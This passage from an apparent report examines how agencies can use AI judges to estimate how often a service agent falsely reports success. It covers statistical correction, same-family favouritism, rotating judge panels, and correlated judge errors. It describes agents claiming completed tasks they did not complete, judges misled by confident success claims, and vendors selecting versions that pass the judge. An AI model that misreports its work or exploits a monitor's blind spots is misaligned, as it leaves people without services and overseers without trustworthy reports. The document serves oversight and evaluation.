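Estimate = false share in the human sample + λ × (share flagged in the caseload − share flagged in the sample)

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones. Suppose people find 7.75% of the sample false, and the judge flags 6.8% of the sample but only 5.8% of the whole caseload. The sample then probably has a slightly higher share of bad cases than the caseload. With λ = 0.5, the agency subtracts half of that one-point difference from the human result, which lowers the estimate to 7.25%. If the judge is useless, λ should be close to zero, and the agency keeps the human result.

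This makes PPI++ a safer choice for most agencies, but a poor judge adds little precision. With 400 human checks, the judge that catches 40% of false successes would reduce the margin of error from 2.6 points to about 2.4. A judge as accurate as GPT-5.4 was on the reviewers' comments would reduce it to about 1.8, the same improvement as more than doubling the human sample.

An agency should calibrate the judge again whenever the agent or the judge changes, and should include some fresh cases every month. Rates measured on one agent's conversations may not hold for the next, because a new version of the agent may make different mistakes or describe them more persuasively. A vendor could also pick the version that the judge passes most often, just as it could with self-grades.

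### Judges from the same family

Models are often more lenient when an action is presented as their own, which gives an agency another reason not to use the agent's own model as the judge. A different model from the same developer may not be enough.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open-weight models on 194 prompts. Judges from every family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements. No model judged its own answers.

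Awuni and colleagues measured favouritism by comparing the support each family's answers received from judges of the same family with the support they received from the other judges. Simply checking whether Qwen judges preferred Qwen's answers to everyone else's would have confused favouritism with quality, because Qwen's answers were the best of the four and a fair judge would prefer them too. By this simpler measure, Qwen looked strongly biased (16 points) and Yi, whose answers were the weakest, looked almost neutral.

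| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

All four model families favoured their own answers, by 6.7 points on average. The preference remained after the researchers accounted for human judgements of the same answers, although the humans often disagreed with one another.

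Familiarity may partly explain this. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, word fragment by word fragment, as text from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the statistical effect of belonging to the same family by 61%.

These results come from older models choosing between chat answers, and a preference of 6.7 points doesn't mean that a judge would miss 6.7% more false successes. But a judge from another developer costs an agency little and removes one source of bias. It won't make a poor judge reliable. Awuni and colleagues found that swapping the order of the two answers changed the verdict in 55% of the comparisons.

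### Rotating judges and shared errors

Because one judge may be lenient and another strict, an agency could use several. Running five judges on every conversation costs five times as much as running one, but *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agency can avoid this cost by shuffling the conversations and assigning them to the judges in turn. Each judge then scores an equal share, and the differences in strictness largely cancel out.

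In this test, five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered questions and judged one another. The scores depended heavily on the judge. Claude gave a small Qwen model's answers an average of 6.0 out of 10, while Qwen gave its own answers 8.0, level with the best of the five.

Zhu and colleagues treated the average score of all five judges as the standard and checked how often methods using fewer judgements put a different model first. With the same number of judgements for each method, using a single judge did so 51% of the time, picking a judge at random for each answer 33%, using all five judges on fewer answers 27%, and rotating the judges 20%. On a second test, about mental health support, the single judge put a different model first 20% of the time, and the other three methods never did.

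Rotating judges brings the result closer to the panel's average, but the panel can be wrong. Suppose five judges, reading the same 9,205 conversations, would flag 2%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 8% of them. If each reads a fifth, the agency will get a figure close to their 5% average while paying for only one reading of each conversation, but the actual false share is still 7.7%. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend calibrating the panel against people.

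How much a panel of judges helps depends on whether its members make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each miss 60% of false successes. If their errors are independent, all three will miss the same case 22% of the time (0.6³), so an agency that investigates every case flagged by at least one judge will catch 78%. If they all miss the same cases, the agency will catch 40%, the same as with one judge.

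When judges err independently, their false alarms also add up. If each judge wrongly flags 3% of real successes, the three together will flag almost 9%, or more than 700 of the 8,500. A majority vote would reduce the false alarms, but with judges this weak it would catch only 35% of false successes, fewer than a single judge would.

Limited evidence suggests that AI judges from different developers can make the same errors. Advani's five judges, which came from four developers, rated a conversation 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion on a scale from 0 to 1 if it contained confident claims of success, whether or not the agent had succeeded. A panel of such judges could therefore agree unanimously because the same claim had misled them all.

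Removing the confident language didn't solve the problem. In a second test, three of the judges saw only the list of commands an agent had sent to apps. They tended to treat a long list as a sign of success, and the best AUROC was 0.54. This was true even when the instructions explained that an agent that only looked things up could not have changed anything. Newer judges may share fewer errors.

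Kohli (2026), cited by Awuni and colleagues, found that correlated errors make a panel of judges less diverse than its size suggests. An agency can test its own panel on 100 cases that were reported as successes but that people have confirmed were failures. If three judges each miss 60 of these cases and all three miss the same 22 or so, their errors are close to independent. If all three miss the same 50, the agency would do better to spend the money on payment records that the judges could check than on a fourth judge.

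Even a weak judge can help an agency find people whose requests went wrong. If staff followed up all 537 cases flagged by the judge with 40% sensitivity, they would find 282 people who were still waiting for a refund or a change of address. The same number of random checks would find about 41. The judge would miss another 423 people, who would have to notice for themselves that nothing had happened.
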